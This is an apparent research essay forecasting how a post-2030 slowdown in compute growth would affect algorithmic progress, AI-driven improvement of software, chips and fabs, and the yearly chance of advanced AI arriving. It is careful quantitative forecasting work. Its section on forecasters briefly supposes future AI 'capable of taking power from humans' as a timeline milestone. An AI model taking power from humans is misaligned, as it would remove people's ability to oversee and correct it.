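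The straight-line forecast's author would not extend the lines much beyond one-month tasks, because AI might speed up its own development by then and compute growth might slow around 2030. A commenter under *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* expected compute limits to delay the performance that the older trend predicts for 2030 until sometime between 2030 and 2032. That performance would be enough for one-month tasks at 50% reliability but not at 80%.

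The straight line is therefore a reasonable forecast for the late 2020s, while compute still grows fast, but a much less reliable one for the 2030s. If large runs and experiments help at all, progress will probably slow when their growth falls by about three quarters.

### How fast algorithms improve, and why scale matters

Estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely. Whitfill and colleagues compare the growth in time horizon with the growth in compute and calculate that algorithms improve about 3.5x a year, with a 95% interval of 1.9x to 37x. Their estimate includes gains from later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning, as does Greenblatt's estimate of 4.5x a year. Epoch AI's estimate of 3x a year covers only text prediction. Ho and colleagues' results were higher than earlier estimates but broadly consistent with them.

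These figures may give too much credit to new ideas. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for an estimated 22,000-fold gain in the efficiency of language-model training between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5x a year. They removed modern techniques one at a time from a small model and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same accuracy. Most techniques cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together they cut it by 7.9x, much less than the 21.7x from multiplying the individual savings.

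The researchers then compared how different designs performed as models grew. Before 2017, most language models used a design called long short-term memory (LSTM), which reads text one word at a time. Nearly all large language models now use the Transformer, which processes many words in parallel. The Transformer's advantage increased with model size. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one.

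The other large gain came from a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text. OpenAI researchers published the "Kaplan" rule in 2020, and DeepMind researchers corrected it with the "Chinchilla" rule in 2022. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes the Kaplan rule as the one important mistake in how developers set up their Transformers. The correction matters most in large training runs, because the Kaplan rule becomes more wasteful as compute grows.

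At 2023 levels of compute, these two changes account for 88% of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale. The exact share is uncertain because they extrapolated a long way from small models, the largest with only 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* puts the Transformer's advantage at 10x to 50x at large scale, while Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to 352x. Their results also cover only the first stage of training, which leaves out gains from reinforcement learning.

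If new methods help large models most, slower compute growth reduces algorithmic gains even when researchers find just as many ideas. Suppose a method reduces the compute needed by a factor of four at today's scale and by a factor of eight in training runs ten times larger. A developer whose training compute grows 4x a year would get the larger reduction after 1.7 years, compared with 6.2 years at 1.45x a year. The ideas equation omits this effect because its A depends only on past research, not on the size of the training run.

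Algorithms improve more slowly when compute is held fixed. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* calculates that algorithmic efficiency doubled about every 13 months for training runs of 10¹⁸ FLOP, compared with every eight months in the standard estimate. Nearly all of that gain came from switching to the Transformer, which developers cannot do again. Modern runs are far larger, so the calculation does not give their rate, but it is a reason to doubt that algorithms would keep improving 3x a year if compute stopped growing.

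### Why progress might slow two or three years later

Greenblatt guesses that AI progress will slow "maybe 2-3 years" after compute growth does. Several causes could together produce a lag of about that length.

Developers can protect their largest training runs by taking chips from other uses, which Edelman and Ho thought could work for a year or two. But taking chips from experiments makes it harder for researchers to find better algorithms, which slows progress later. Companies also need time to train, test and release a model after new chips start working. The world's stock of chips keeps growing faster than chip production for several years after production slows.

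The ideas equation adds another delay because algorithmic progress depends on the amount of experiment compute, not directly on its growth rate. On the day growth slows, researchers have as many chips as before. Their supply then falls further below the old trend over the following years.

The length of this delay depends on λ. If λ is 1, ten times as many experiments make research ten times as fast. The AI Futures Project's model, which draws on interviews and surveys of researchers, implies a speed-up of only about 2.5x, or a λ of about 0.4. The table assumes that experiment compute grows 3.4x a year until year 0 and 1.5x a year afterwards, which is a third as fast on a logarithmic scale. It shows speed as a share of the old speed. The time horizon figures also assume that growth in training compute slows at year 0 and that λ/β stays at 0.95.

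| Years after compute slows | Algorithms, λ = 1 | Algorithms, λ = 0.4 | Time horizon, λ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 66% |
| 1 | 60% | 77% | 55% |
| 2 | 47% | 64% | 48% |
| 3 | 42% | 56% | 45% |
| 5 | 37% | 47% | 40% |
| In the long run | 33% | 33% | 33% |

Whitfill and colleagues leave this delay out of their forecast because they expect algorithms to adjust within months when compute grows fast, but the adjustment takes longer when growth is slow. With λ at 0.4, algorithms still improve at more than half their old speed after three years.

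When compute growth slows, time horizon growth immediately drops by a third, because training runs stop growing as fast. Developers can postpone that drop only by moving chips into training. Most of the slowdown could plausibly come two or three years later, but progress would probably slow gradually rather than continue at full speed and then suddenly fall.

### What if a developer had a tenth of the compute?

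A 2026 analysis based on the AI Futures Project's model covers a sudden cut in compute rather than slower growth. It compares two developers with equally capable AI. One keeps its research compute constant, while the other loses 90% of its research compute and stays at that lower level. The second developer takes about six times as long to reach the next milestones, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8 times.

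The analysis treats AI development as one continuous training run. Each year adds effective compute equal to that year's training compute multiplied by the efficiency of current algorithms. After the cut, each year at first adds only a tenth as much, so progress slows tenfold. But algorithms keep improving, so later years add more and progress partly recovers.

The smaller developer therefore reaches each level of capability with better algorithms than the larger one had at that level. Having already found the easier ideas, it also makes further improvements more slowly. If the cut reduces research effort by a factor k, the ideas equation gives a slowdown of:

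slowdown = k^(1/(1+β)) × 10^(β/(1+β))

For example, if research effort falls by a factor of 2.5 and β is 1.7, the slowdown is sixfold. It would be about 2.5-fold if ideas hardly become harder to find (β near 0), and would approach tenfold if they quickly become much harder to find (a very large β). The true slowdown could be larger than the formula gives, because developers sometimes have to train a new model from scratch, which takes much longer with a tenth of the chips.

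Slower compute growth opens a similar gap within a few years. If growth falls from 4x to 1.45x a year, then after about 2.3 years a developer has a tenth of the compute it would have had on the old trend. The sixfold figure does not apply directly to that developer, because its compute keeps growing, while the analysis makes its comparison with a developer whose compute is constant.

The effect of a slowdown also depends on when it starts. In another calculation with the AI Futures Project's model, stopping all growth in research and training compute at the start of 2027 roughly quadruples the remaining time until AI can automate coding. Stopping it at the start of 2029 less than doubles the remaining time, because developers have had two more years of compute growth and are already close to automating coding.

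## Whether AI can speed up its hardware or progress without it

The slow path assumes that people set the pace at which algorithms, chips and fabs improve. Even if AI has not transformed the economy by 2032, it might soon afterwards become good enough to do much of the work of improving them. In 2025 the research organisation Forethought described three kinds of "intelligence explosion" that could follow. AI could find better software for existing chips, design better chips for existing fabs, or help build more fabs and equipment. Each is a feedback loop, because it leads to more capable AI, which can then do the same work better.

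| Loop | What AI has to do | Rough time for one round | Physical step that limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Find better algorithms and training methods | Days to several months | Running experiments and training models |
| Chip design | Get more computation from the same silicon | One to two years | Making the new chips and replacing old ones |
| Manufacturing | Build fabs and production machines faster | Three to five years | Making tools, constructing plants, raising yields |

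### Better software on the chips that exist

A developer can use better software almost at once. A faster program for multiplying matrices helps the same day, and a better training method helps as soon as the developer has trained a model with it.

Ryan Greenblatt expects full automation of AI research to bring four or five years' worth of AI progress in one year. Better algorithms would have to make up for the chips that would normally have arrived over those years, so he estimated on the Dwarkesh Podcast that five years of AI progress would take about eight years' worth of algorithmic progress. If algorithms normally improve 3x a year, eight years' worth is a 6,600-fold gain. Compute growing 1.45x a year would need almost 24 years to increase as much, so if Greenblatt is right, slow chip production would hardly matter.

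Greenblatt argues that developers can train AI on small research tasks, such as using a few chips to train a much smaller model to a set accuracy in less time. The result is easy to measure, so reinforcement learning can reward whatever worked. Partial success is also visible, which is often not true of a mathematical proof, and improvements found separately can usually be combined. He expects skills learned on thousands of such tasks to carry over fairly well to research on large models.

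Dwarkesh Patel doubted that they would carry over far enough. Some advances, such as the discovery of scaling laws (the regular relationship between compute and performance), came from a new way of thinking about the problem, which is hard to reward in a short exercise. He also pointed out that many researchers were already trying to make models reason in 2022 but succeeded only after compute was much more plentiful. Greenblatt replied that those researchers had lost a lot of time to bugs and badly chosen settings, many of which skilled AI workers could have avoided.

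They also disagreed about data. Patel thinks much recent progress came from experts who wrote examples and exercises for models to learn from. Greenblatt guessed that companies spend 10 to 20 times as much on compute as on such data, and said that knowing which exercises to build matters more than hiring more experts. Patel answered that an input can be essential even when little is spent on it, just as the economy would stop without oil, which is only 1.5% of GDP. That is right, but AI can already write many of the exercises, so a shortage of experts seems less likely to stop the software loop than a shortage of compute.

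### How far experiments limit software progress

Suppose a research project takes ten weeks, six for planning, coding and analysis and four for running experiments. If an AI did the six weeks of work instantly, the project would still take four weeks, making it only 2.5 times as fast. To speed it up further, the AI would have to learn more from each experiment or use smaller ones.

Greenblatt thinks AI could do both to some extent. Developers could train smaller models and study more carefully which results from small experiments hold at large scale. But he thinks the part of research AI is most likely to struggle with is making decisions about very large experiments, because a company can run only a few such experiments. AI researchers also run on chips, which cannot be used for experiments at the same time.

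Nobody has a good measure of how far research labour can replace experiments. The main attempt used changes in the relative prices of labour and compute, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes it as inconclusive. The paper suggests that AI companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and compare the results. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

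Fixed compute could also limit software progress if new algorithms work well only in large training runs, as the evidence on the Transformer suggests. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case:

capabilities = min(A, T) × T

Here A is the quality of algorithms, T is training compute, and "min" means whichever is smaller. While A is below T, better algorithms make AI more capable. Once A reaches T, better algorithms don't help until the developer gets more compute. In practice, the limit is unlikely to be this strict. Researchers may also have found methods that suit large training runs because compute was growing fast. If so, slower growth would lead them to look for methods that suit the chips they have.

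Automated research may also progress in spurts. Suppose training has two necessary parts that each use half the compute, and AI makes one part ten times as efficient. Total compute then falls to 55% of what it was, a 1.8x gain in efficiency. Even if that part needed no compute, the gain would be only 2x. Google reported in 2025 that its coding agent AlphaEvolve had sped up an important program for training Gemini by 23%, which shortened the whole training run by 1%.

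OpenAI expects the same pattern in research as a whole. As AI takes over some tasks, the ones it does badly will take up more of researchers' time and hold back progress. Compute may also become more important as other bottlenecks shrink.

### What developers measured in 2026

AI systems have become "increasingly integral" to research at leading AI companies, according to Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, a report on an expert workshop. The companies have published several figures on how much the systems help, which Cunningham and colleagues collected:

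- Anthropic's staff estimated in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive.
- The number of lines of code that each Anthropic engineer added to its software per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026.
- In an Anthropic comparison of research decisions, its Mythos Preview model did better than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for its 2025 models.
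- The share of OpenAI's research compute that runs AI coding tools grew 100-fold in six months.

These figures probably overstate the effect on AI progress. People are poor judges of how much time a tool saves them, and in METR's 2026 survey technical workers reported gains of only 1.4x to 2x. Lines of code measure activity more than results. OpenAI's 100-fold rise shows that its researchers find the tools valuable, but the share must have started below 1%, since a share cannot exceed 100%. On published tests of AI research, models generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours to solve an optimisation problem, but they often failed at complex debugging.

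### Is the software loop strong enough to sustain itself?

Cunningham and colleagues looked for the point at which AI progress would keep accelerating without any more researchers or chips. Full automation does not guarantee this. If each improvement is much harder to find than the last, automated research can still slow down. They therefore multiply three quantities, and progress sustains its own acceleration if the result is above 1:

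loop strength = return to research × effect of AI capabilities on research effort × effect of algorithms on AI capabilities

The return to research compares how fast algorithms improve with how fast research effort grows. Both have grown about 3x a year, so the return is set at 1. Capabilities are measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. A tenfold gain in compute or algorithmic efficiency adds about 15 ECI points.

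With a return of 1, finding the next tenfold improvement as fast as the last one takes ten times as much research effort. To keep that pace, the 15 points gained from the last improvement must make research about ten times as productive, or roughly 15% more productive per point.

To estimate the actual effect, the researchers compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025 alongside Anthropic's first coding agent, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assumed that the older model gave engineers no benefit and accepted the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported for Mythos Preview. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, so the loop has a strength of about 0.56 and does not sustain itself. It would do so only if the reported gain were more than tenfold.

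The true strength is probably lower, because engineers' work is only part of what research needs. If the gain is 1.4x to 2x, as in METR's survey, the strength is about 0.14 to 0.28.

But the threshold is uncertain too. One estimate in the paper is that total algorithmic progress is 10x a year instead of 3x. That would raise the return to research to 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7%, which is below the 9% estimate. The gains from METR's survey would still be below the threshold. The result is good evidence that the loop was not far above the threshold in 2026, but it doesn't rule out that the loop was close to it.

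A feedback loop with a strength below 1 still speeds up progress. At a strength of 0.56, each improvement leads to further improvements worth 0.56 of the original, those lead to more worth 0.31, and so on, for a total of about 2.3 times the original. At 0.14, the total is about 1.2 times. If compute grew by only 1.45x a year, algorithms would improve by about 1.4x a year without this feedback and by 1.5x to 2.2x with it. AI could therefore offset much of the slowdown in algorithms without starting an explosion.

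The effect of each extra point also seems to be rising. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt raised his probability of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a little below 30%. He did so after seeing how well models handled very large programming tasks with easily checked results.

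However, those tasks suit AI unusually well. Cunningham and colleagues think AI progress is more likely to speed up first in narrow areas with quick, reliable feedback, such as programming and mathematics, than in everything the economy needs. Algorithms could then improve quickly while AI remained mediocre at running a business or a factory.

### Better chips from the same fabs

AI that designs better chips would increase compute without more wafers. It could improve individual circuits, arrange them better on the die, or adapt chips and models to each other.

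AI tools have already helped design commercial chips, but the measured gains are small. Nvidia reported in 2022 that reinforcement learning had produced circuits for adding numbers that were just as fast as those from standard design software and up to 25% smaller. Its Hopper chips, such as the H100, contain nearly 13,000 circuits designed by AI. Even if each had 10,000 transistors, together they would make up less than 0.2% of the H100's 80 billion transistors.

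Google reported in 2024 that its AlphaChip system had arranged parts of a new TPU with 6.2% less wiring than its engineers had used. Shorter wires save power and time, but the figure is Google's own and doesn't measure how much faster the whole chip runs. Outside researchers who rebuilt the method found that conventional software often did as well or better. Google replied that they had not first trained the system on earlier chips, as the method requires.

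Future AI could achieve much more than these tools. Better design has multiplied computing speed per unit of chip area by about 1.1 a year. If AI fit two years of that progress into each year, design would contribute 1.21x a year, and compute growth would rise from 1.45x to about 1.6x a year. After five years, the world would have at most 1.6 times as much compute as it would without AI's help. A larger jump is possible, since Nvidia once doubled the speed of each transistor in a single generation. But designers have already introduced matrix units and shorter number formats, so AI would have to find new ideas of similar value.

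Making, testing and packaging a useful number of chips takes many months after the design is finished, and this time is hard to shorten. If the first chips have a serious fault, the designers must correct it and send a new version through the fab. AI could avoid some of these repeats by finding more faults in simulation, but it could not make the fab process wafers much faster.

New designs also improve only the chips that fabs have yet to make. When the world's stock of compute grows 1.45x a year, one year's new chips provide about a third of it. If a new design made every one of those chips twice as fast, the stock at the end of the first year would be only about 30% larger than without the design. A doubling of software efficiency, by contrast, can reach every chip within months.

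### How much could AI speed up fabs?

An engineer with more than three years' experience building AI systems for chip fabs has estimated the effect of an AI that can do all office work on a computer at ten times human speed. World capacity for chips at 7 nanometres and below would grow 16.8 to 18.2% a year, instead of the 14% that SEMI projected. Capacity for chips of all kinds would grow 8.4 to 9.1% a year, instead of 7%.

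AI could help most with planning and yield. Better schedules might cut three to six months from a fab's construction. AI could also trace defects faster, help fabs avoid losing whole batches of wafers, and train technicians.

But much of the remaining time goes to physical processes. Concrete often takes about a month to reach full strength, and some faults in new equipment appear only after it has run for weeks or months. ASML needs four to five months to assemble an EUV machine, or seven to nine including installation at the fab. Engineers also cannot simulate yields accurately, because thousands of process steps affect each other. A change in step 50 may cause a defect in step 350, and some defects appear only when the fab runs at full volume. Engineers therefore have to test changes on real wafers, and each batch takes months to make, even though AI can analyse it in minutes.

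The engineer is 70 to 80% confident in this account of the bottlenecks and much less confident about what advanced AI could do. The engineer calls the growth figure a guess. It would look too low if ASML raised its output from about 65 machines a year to more than 200 within two years, or if AI could predict yields without test wafers.

The estimate could be too low for the 2030s for two further reasons. First, it covers only the first two or three years after such an AI appears, while a new fab takes three to five years to reach useful output, so it mostly leaves out fabs that companies would decide to build because of the AI. Second, an AI that could do all office work would be so valuable that customers could offer ASML and its suppliers much larger orders and longer contracts, which might speed up expansion more than better planning would.

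The 14% baseline may also be too low. If capacity would otherwise grow 22% a year, in line with the EUV fleet in the late 2020s, the same proportional increase would raise that to 26 to 29%. Chipmakers would still need to obtain the extra machines.

If the estimate is right, the AI would change the slow path very little. With chips improving 1.2x a year, compute would grow 1.40x to 1.42x a year instead of 1.37x. After ten years, the world would have 27 to 44% more leading-edge capacity than without the AI, about as much as one extra year of compute growth.

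### Robots and automated construction

Greenblatt expects larger gains if AI also becomes good at physical research and production. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he described an "industrial explosion" in which AI systems would design chips and robots, build fabs and run factories, and the growing output would provide more compute and more robots. This would require AI to be good at technical work, but not at politics or management. Patel noted that robots already perform fairly well when a person controls them remotely, which suggests that they mainly lack good enough AI.

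The fab engineer included humanoid robots in the estimate but expected them to add very little inside a fab. Specialised machines already move and process the wafers, so people mostly do maintenance and repairs. Better maintenance might raise output by less than 1%, and a robot that fitted the wrong seal could cause enormous losses. Chipmakers would probably test robots for months before letting them near machines that cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

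Robots could help more outside the finished fab, in construction and in making parts such as the mirrors for EUV machines. If robots cut construction time in America from 38 months to the 18 that the fab engineer gives for Taiwan, each new American fab would open 20 months earlier. Even if fabs worldwide opened 20 months earlier, the result would be a one-time increase in capacity of about 24%, assuming capacity grows 14% a year. Faster construction would raise the growth rate only if chipmakers also started more fabs each year.

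That would require more EUV machines. If chipmakers owned about 860 at the end of 2031 and ASML made 110 a year, the fleet would grow 13% in 2032. Doubling ASML's output would raise that to 26%. Suppliers would first have to build new workshops before they could make any extra mirrors. Robots would also have to learn some of the most precise work in industry, and no one has yet shown that they can do it.

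According to the newsletter Import AI, Patel expects automated production to eventually bring the price of compute down towards the cost of raw materials and tools, but only after AI has changed the economy enormously. Until then, he thinks demand from AI could make compute ten or more times as expensive.

Local opposition could also slow construction, however good the robots are. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 American data-centre projects that developers cancelled in the first three months of 2026 because of local resistance.

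### What could change by 2037

Suppose AI becomes good enough in 2032 to start speeding up all three loops. The table compares how much effective compute each loop could add by 2037, over the slow path. The assumptions are illustrative but fairly generous to hardware.

| Loop | Assumption | Extra effective compute by 2037 |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Algorithms improve 2x a year instead of 1.4x | About 6x |
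| Chip design | Design contributes 1.21x a year instead of 1.1x | At most 1.6x |
| Fabs, with AI doing office work | Capacity grows 17–18% a year instead of 14% | 1.1x to 1.2x |
| Fabs, with robots | Capacity growth doubles to 28% from 2035 | About 1.3x |

Only software could end the slow path within five years. If automated research came close to Greenblatt's forecast, the gain would be hundreds or thousands of times larger than the table's sixfold gain. The main uncertainty is how much researchers can learn from a nearly fixed number of chips. The 2026 measurements are more consistent with software partly offsetting the slowdown than with an explosion in progress, but they come from AI much weaker than 2032's is likely to be.

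Better chip design could noticeably increase compute by 2037, but only by about one extra year's growth. New fabs would come too late to change compute growth much by then. A chipmaker that used new AI to plan a fab in 2032 would probably get its first large output in 2035 or 2036, and a larger ASML would deliver its machines at about the same time. If robots learn to build fabs and their tools, most of the extra compute would come in the 2040s.

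## What the slower path means for forecasts of advanced AI

*Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an article that the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours updated in October 2026, argues that if advanced AI does not arrive in the next five years, it is probably less likely to arrive in the five years after that, though people often assume the chance stays about the same. Researchers are most likely to reach advanced AI while their compute and their numbers are growing fastest, and both will probably grow more slowly from about 2030. The chance of success in any one year would then be highest before the slowdown, and the remaining probability would be spread over several decades.

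### The chance per year

The following example is illustrative, because nobody has measured the number it starts from. Suppose that each tenfold increase in training compute brings a 15% chance of reaching a certain capability, such as doing all the work of an AI researcher. If compute grows by a factor of g in a year, the chance for that year is:

yearly chance = 1 − 0.85^(log₁₀ g)

The exponent is the fraction of a tenfold increase, on a logarithmic scale, that one year of growth provides. At 3.5x growth a year, the exponent is 0.54 and the yearly chance is 8.5%. At 1.55x, the top of the likely range for the 2030s, the exponent is 0.19 and the chance falls to 3.0%. At 1.4x, the chance is 2.3%.

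This calculation leaves out algorithms, which amounts to assuming that their progress slows in proportion to compute growth. If algorithms instead improve 3x a year regardless of compute, effective compute grows 10.5x a year while compute grows 3.5x. A yearly chance of 8.5% then corresponds to 8.3% for each tenfold increase in effective compute. After compute growth slows to 1.55x a year, effective compute still grows 4.65x a year, so the yearly chance falls only to 5.6%. With Ryan Greenblatt's higher estimate for algorithms, 4.5x a year, the yearly chance falls from 8.5% to 6.0%.

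The table starts at the end of 2026, before AI has the capability. Compute grows 3.5x a year until the end of 2031, and in the last two columns growth then slows to 1.55x a year. Each percentage is the chance that AI reaches the capability by the end of that year.

| End of year | Compute keeps growing 3.5x | Compute slows, algorithms keep their pace | Compute and algorithms both slow |
|---|---|---|---|
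| 2031 | 36% | 36% | 36% |
| 2036 | 59% | 52% | 45% |
| 2041 | 73% | 64% | 53% |
| 2051 | 89% | 80% | 65% |

The slowdown delays the later dates in a forecast much more than the median. If compute growth and algorithmic progress both slow, the date by which advanced AI has a 50% chance of arriving moves back about five years, from late 2034 to early 2040. The date for an 80% chance moves back about 24 years, from 2045 to 2069.

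The truth probably lies between the last two columns, because researchers need compute for the experiments that lead to better algorithms. In the last column, progress that used to take two years takes 5.7 years. This agrees with 80,000 Hours, which expects two years' progress to take five to seven years if growth in compute and in the research workforce both slow dramatically. If only growth in compute slows, it expects three to five years.

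### What the absence of advanced AI in 2032 would reveal

If advanced AI still doesn't exist in 2032, that will also be evidence that it is harder to build than many people expected. This is a selection effect, because if advanced AI were easy to build, it would probably exist by then. This evidence lowers the chance of advanced AI being built in any given year after 2032, even if compute keeps growing as fast as before.

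Suppose a forecaster in 2026 thinks a task is equally likely to be easy, with a 25% chance of success for each tenfold increase in compute, or hard, with a 5% chance. The average is 15%, as before. If compute grows 3.5x a year, five years provide 2.7 tenfold increases. The chance that those years pass without success is 46% if the task is easy and 87% if it is hard.

A forecaster who sees no success by the end of 2031 should therefore lower the probability that the task is easy from 50% to 34%. With compute growing 1.55x a year, this lowers the yearly chance of success from about 3% to 2.5%, and the chance of success in the following ten years from 26% to 21%. The drop is larger for a forecaster who was less certain to begin with. If the two possibilities were 29% and 1%, for example, the yearly chance would drop to 2%. In both cases, slower compute growth accounts for most of the fall in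 the yearly chance from 8.5%.

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, based a whole forecasting method on this kind of reasoning. Davidson was forecasting artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and at no greater cost. The method treats AI research as a series of trials, each of which might have produced AGI. A trial can be a calendar year, or a fixed percentage increase in researchers' total work or in compute. In one version, the chance that the next trial succeeds is:

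chance = 1 / (X + n)

Here 1/X is the chance on the first trial and n is the number of failures so far. If the chance was 1 in 300 in 1956, when the field began, 64 years without AGI lowered it only to 1 in 364. Failure to reach AGI is weak evidence when success was unlikely. Failure during the late 2020s would be stronger evidence, because many forecasters expect AGI then.

Davidson's results also depend heavily on how fast inputs grow, because faster growth fits more trials into each year. The central estimate for AGI by 2036 was 4% with calendar years as trials, 8% with researchers' work and 15% with compute. In the compute version, it was 11% if spending reached $100 million by 2036 and 20% if it reached $100 billion. These percentages are out of date, since they predate ChatGPT and developers have long passed the lower spending figure. The difference between them still shows how much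 a forecast can change when only input growth changes.

A forecaster in 2032 would know much more than whether AGI existed, but Davidson's method deliberately ignores the rest. If AI could already do nearly all of a researcher's job, AGI might be close despite earlier failures to build it. Davidson also tried versions in which AGI requires several separate achievements. In these, the yearly chance of reaching AGI starts very low and rises for decades before slowly falling, so early failures are a poor guide to later years.

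Forecasts also depend on why compute growth slows. If investors lose interest, AI has probably disappointed them, but if ASML and TSMC cannot keep up with orders, AI is probably earning a lot of money and may be close to doing much more. A commenter under *Slowdown After 2028* similarly separated the direct effect of slower compute growth from what could be inferred from it about AI progress.

### What forecasters expect after 2030

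Forecasters mean different things by advanced AI, so their dates are not directly comparable. The AI Futures Project forecasts an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August 2026 the group reported that its forecasts had moved slightly earlier again.

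Brendan Halstead, who worked on the August update, gives a 60% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. These figures imply a chance of about 24% a year until 2030 and, if it has not arrived by then, about 13% a year for the next five years. The yearly chance roughly halves even though the project's model includes AI speeding up its own development. The AI Futures Project told a reader that one reason for the long tail is that compute and human labour grow more slowly further into the future.

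These forecasts assume that companies go as fast as is technically feasible, so regulation or a voluntary pause would delay the Automated Coder. The model's compute figures date from December 2025, and Halstead has since come to expect higher investment, which would bring the later dates forward.

80,000 Hours uses a stricter definition of AGI, a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks better than humans, and puts the chance of AGI by 2035 above 50%. Very roughly, it assigns 40% to AI having transformative effects within a few years, 30% to this taking longer but happening before 2036, and 30% to everything else, including decades in which the world looks fairly normal. The author warns that these figures could easily shift by 25 percentage points from one day to the next.

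If the first period ends with 2029, the yearly chance falls from about 15% to 11% in the early 2030s, a much smaller drop than in the illustrative example. In the article's forecast, progress slows gradually, and AI that is nearly good enough in 2029 might need only a little more improvement.

In 2025 Jaime Sevilla and Yafah Edelman of Epoch AI discussed when AI will be able to do all cognitive tasks as cheaply as a human. One thought 2034 was most likely. The other chose 2035, with a 90% interval from 2027 to 2045 or 2050. They expected the largest training run of 2030 to use about 10²⁹ FLOP. The 2034 estimate is based on a further hundredfold increase by then, or 3.2x a year. At 1.55x a year, the same increase would take until about 2041.

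Sevilla and Edelman thought that after 2030 growth might slow radically, or automation might increase production, which would pay for more automation. One of the two forecasters expected developments by 2040 to be so extreme that forecasting would no longer work.

Greenblatt's median for full automation of AI research is around 2030 or 2031. But if AI capable of taking power from humans arrives only around 2040, he expects the economic value of AI to grow slowly for a long time, with faster progress near the end. On this path, the yearly chance of such AI arriving would fall and later rise again. If progress were steadier, chipmakers would have time to build many more fabs before 2040.

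Vladimir Nesov thinks that if AI has not reached "crucial capability thresholds" with the compute available around 2030, it could take "possibly decades" to do so, because another 2,000-fold increase in compute would take until 2045 or 2050. He defines these thresholds only loosely and gives no probabilities. He also expects that increase to help less than the previous one, because developers are running out of natural text. He estimates that the largest model of 2028 or 2029 could need 1,400 trillion tokens to make the best use of its compute. Developers might have to repeat 100 trillion tokens 14 times, which would probably not work well.

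Nesov does not particularly expect this path but cannot confidently rule it out. It would require reinforcement learning to stop producing large gains and no other transformative advance to arrive before 2045. The first condition has become less plausible since he wrote. In August 2025 the 80,000 Hours writer predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. By September 2026 the best model had solved nearly all of even the hardest problems.

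The philosopher Toby Ord expects an earlier slowdown, appreciable from 2027, but gives no date for advanced AI. In 2026 he estimated that compute for reinforcement learning could grow about tenfold before it equalled the compute for the first stage of training, and perhaps tenfold again after that. By October, according to 80,000 Hours, reinforcement learning already used most of the training compute, so the fastest growth in its compute is over. If no new source of improvement replaces that growth, the chance of advanced AI arriving in a given year could peak before 2030.

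### Why the yearly chance might fall less

AI capability may depend on the passage of time rather than tenfold increases in compute, because some important jobs may require data that companies can collect only by using AI in the real world for years. More chips would not speed that up much, so slower compute growth would hardly change the yearly chance of developing advanced AI. To account for this possibility, Davidson gave calendar time, researchers' work and compute equal weight in one estimate.

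New methods could also arrive at any time. Humans learn from far less data than AI models do, and a commenter under *Slowdown After 2028* pointed out that researchers might not discover how to match this by 2027 or 2035. 80,000 Hours counts a new source of AI progress every year or two, and a more fundamental advance, such as deep learning or the Transformer, about once a decade.

If such discoveries add a 2% chance of success each year, however fast compute grows, the yearly chance in the illustrative example falls from 10.3% to 4.9% when compute growth slows. That is a drop of about half, compared with two thirds without them. But according to the article, researchers can be expected to keep finding new sources of progress only while compute and research talent keep growing, so the extra 2% might shrink too.

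The strongest objection is that existing computers may already be powerful enough for advanced AI, and that researchers just have not found the right algorithms. By one rough estimate, a human brain performs about 3 × 10²³ FLOP in a lifetime. Training GPT-4 took almost 70 times as much. (Evolution needed vastly more to produce the brain, so finding the right algorithm could take much more compute than running it.)

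If this is right, success depends on how many experiments researchers can run, and in the 2030s they will have more compute for experiments than ever before, even if the supply grows slowly. The yearly chance of success could then stay level or rise, as long as ideas become harder to find only slowly. If ideas quickly become harder to find, the chance falls roughly as in the example.
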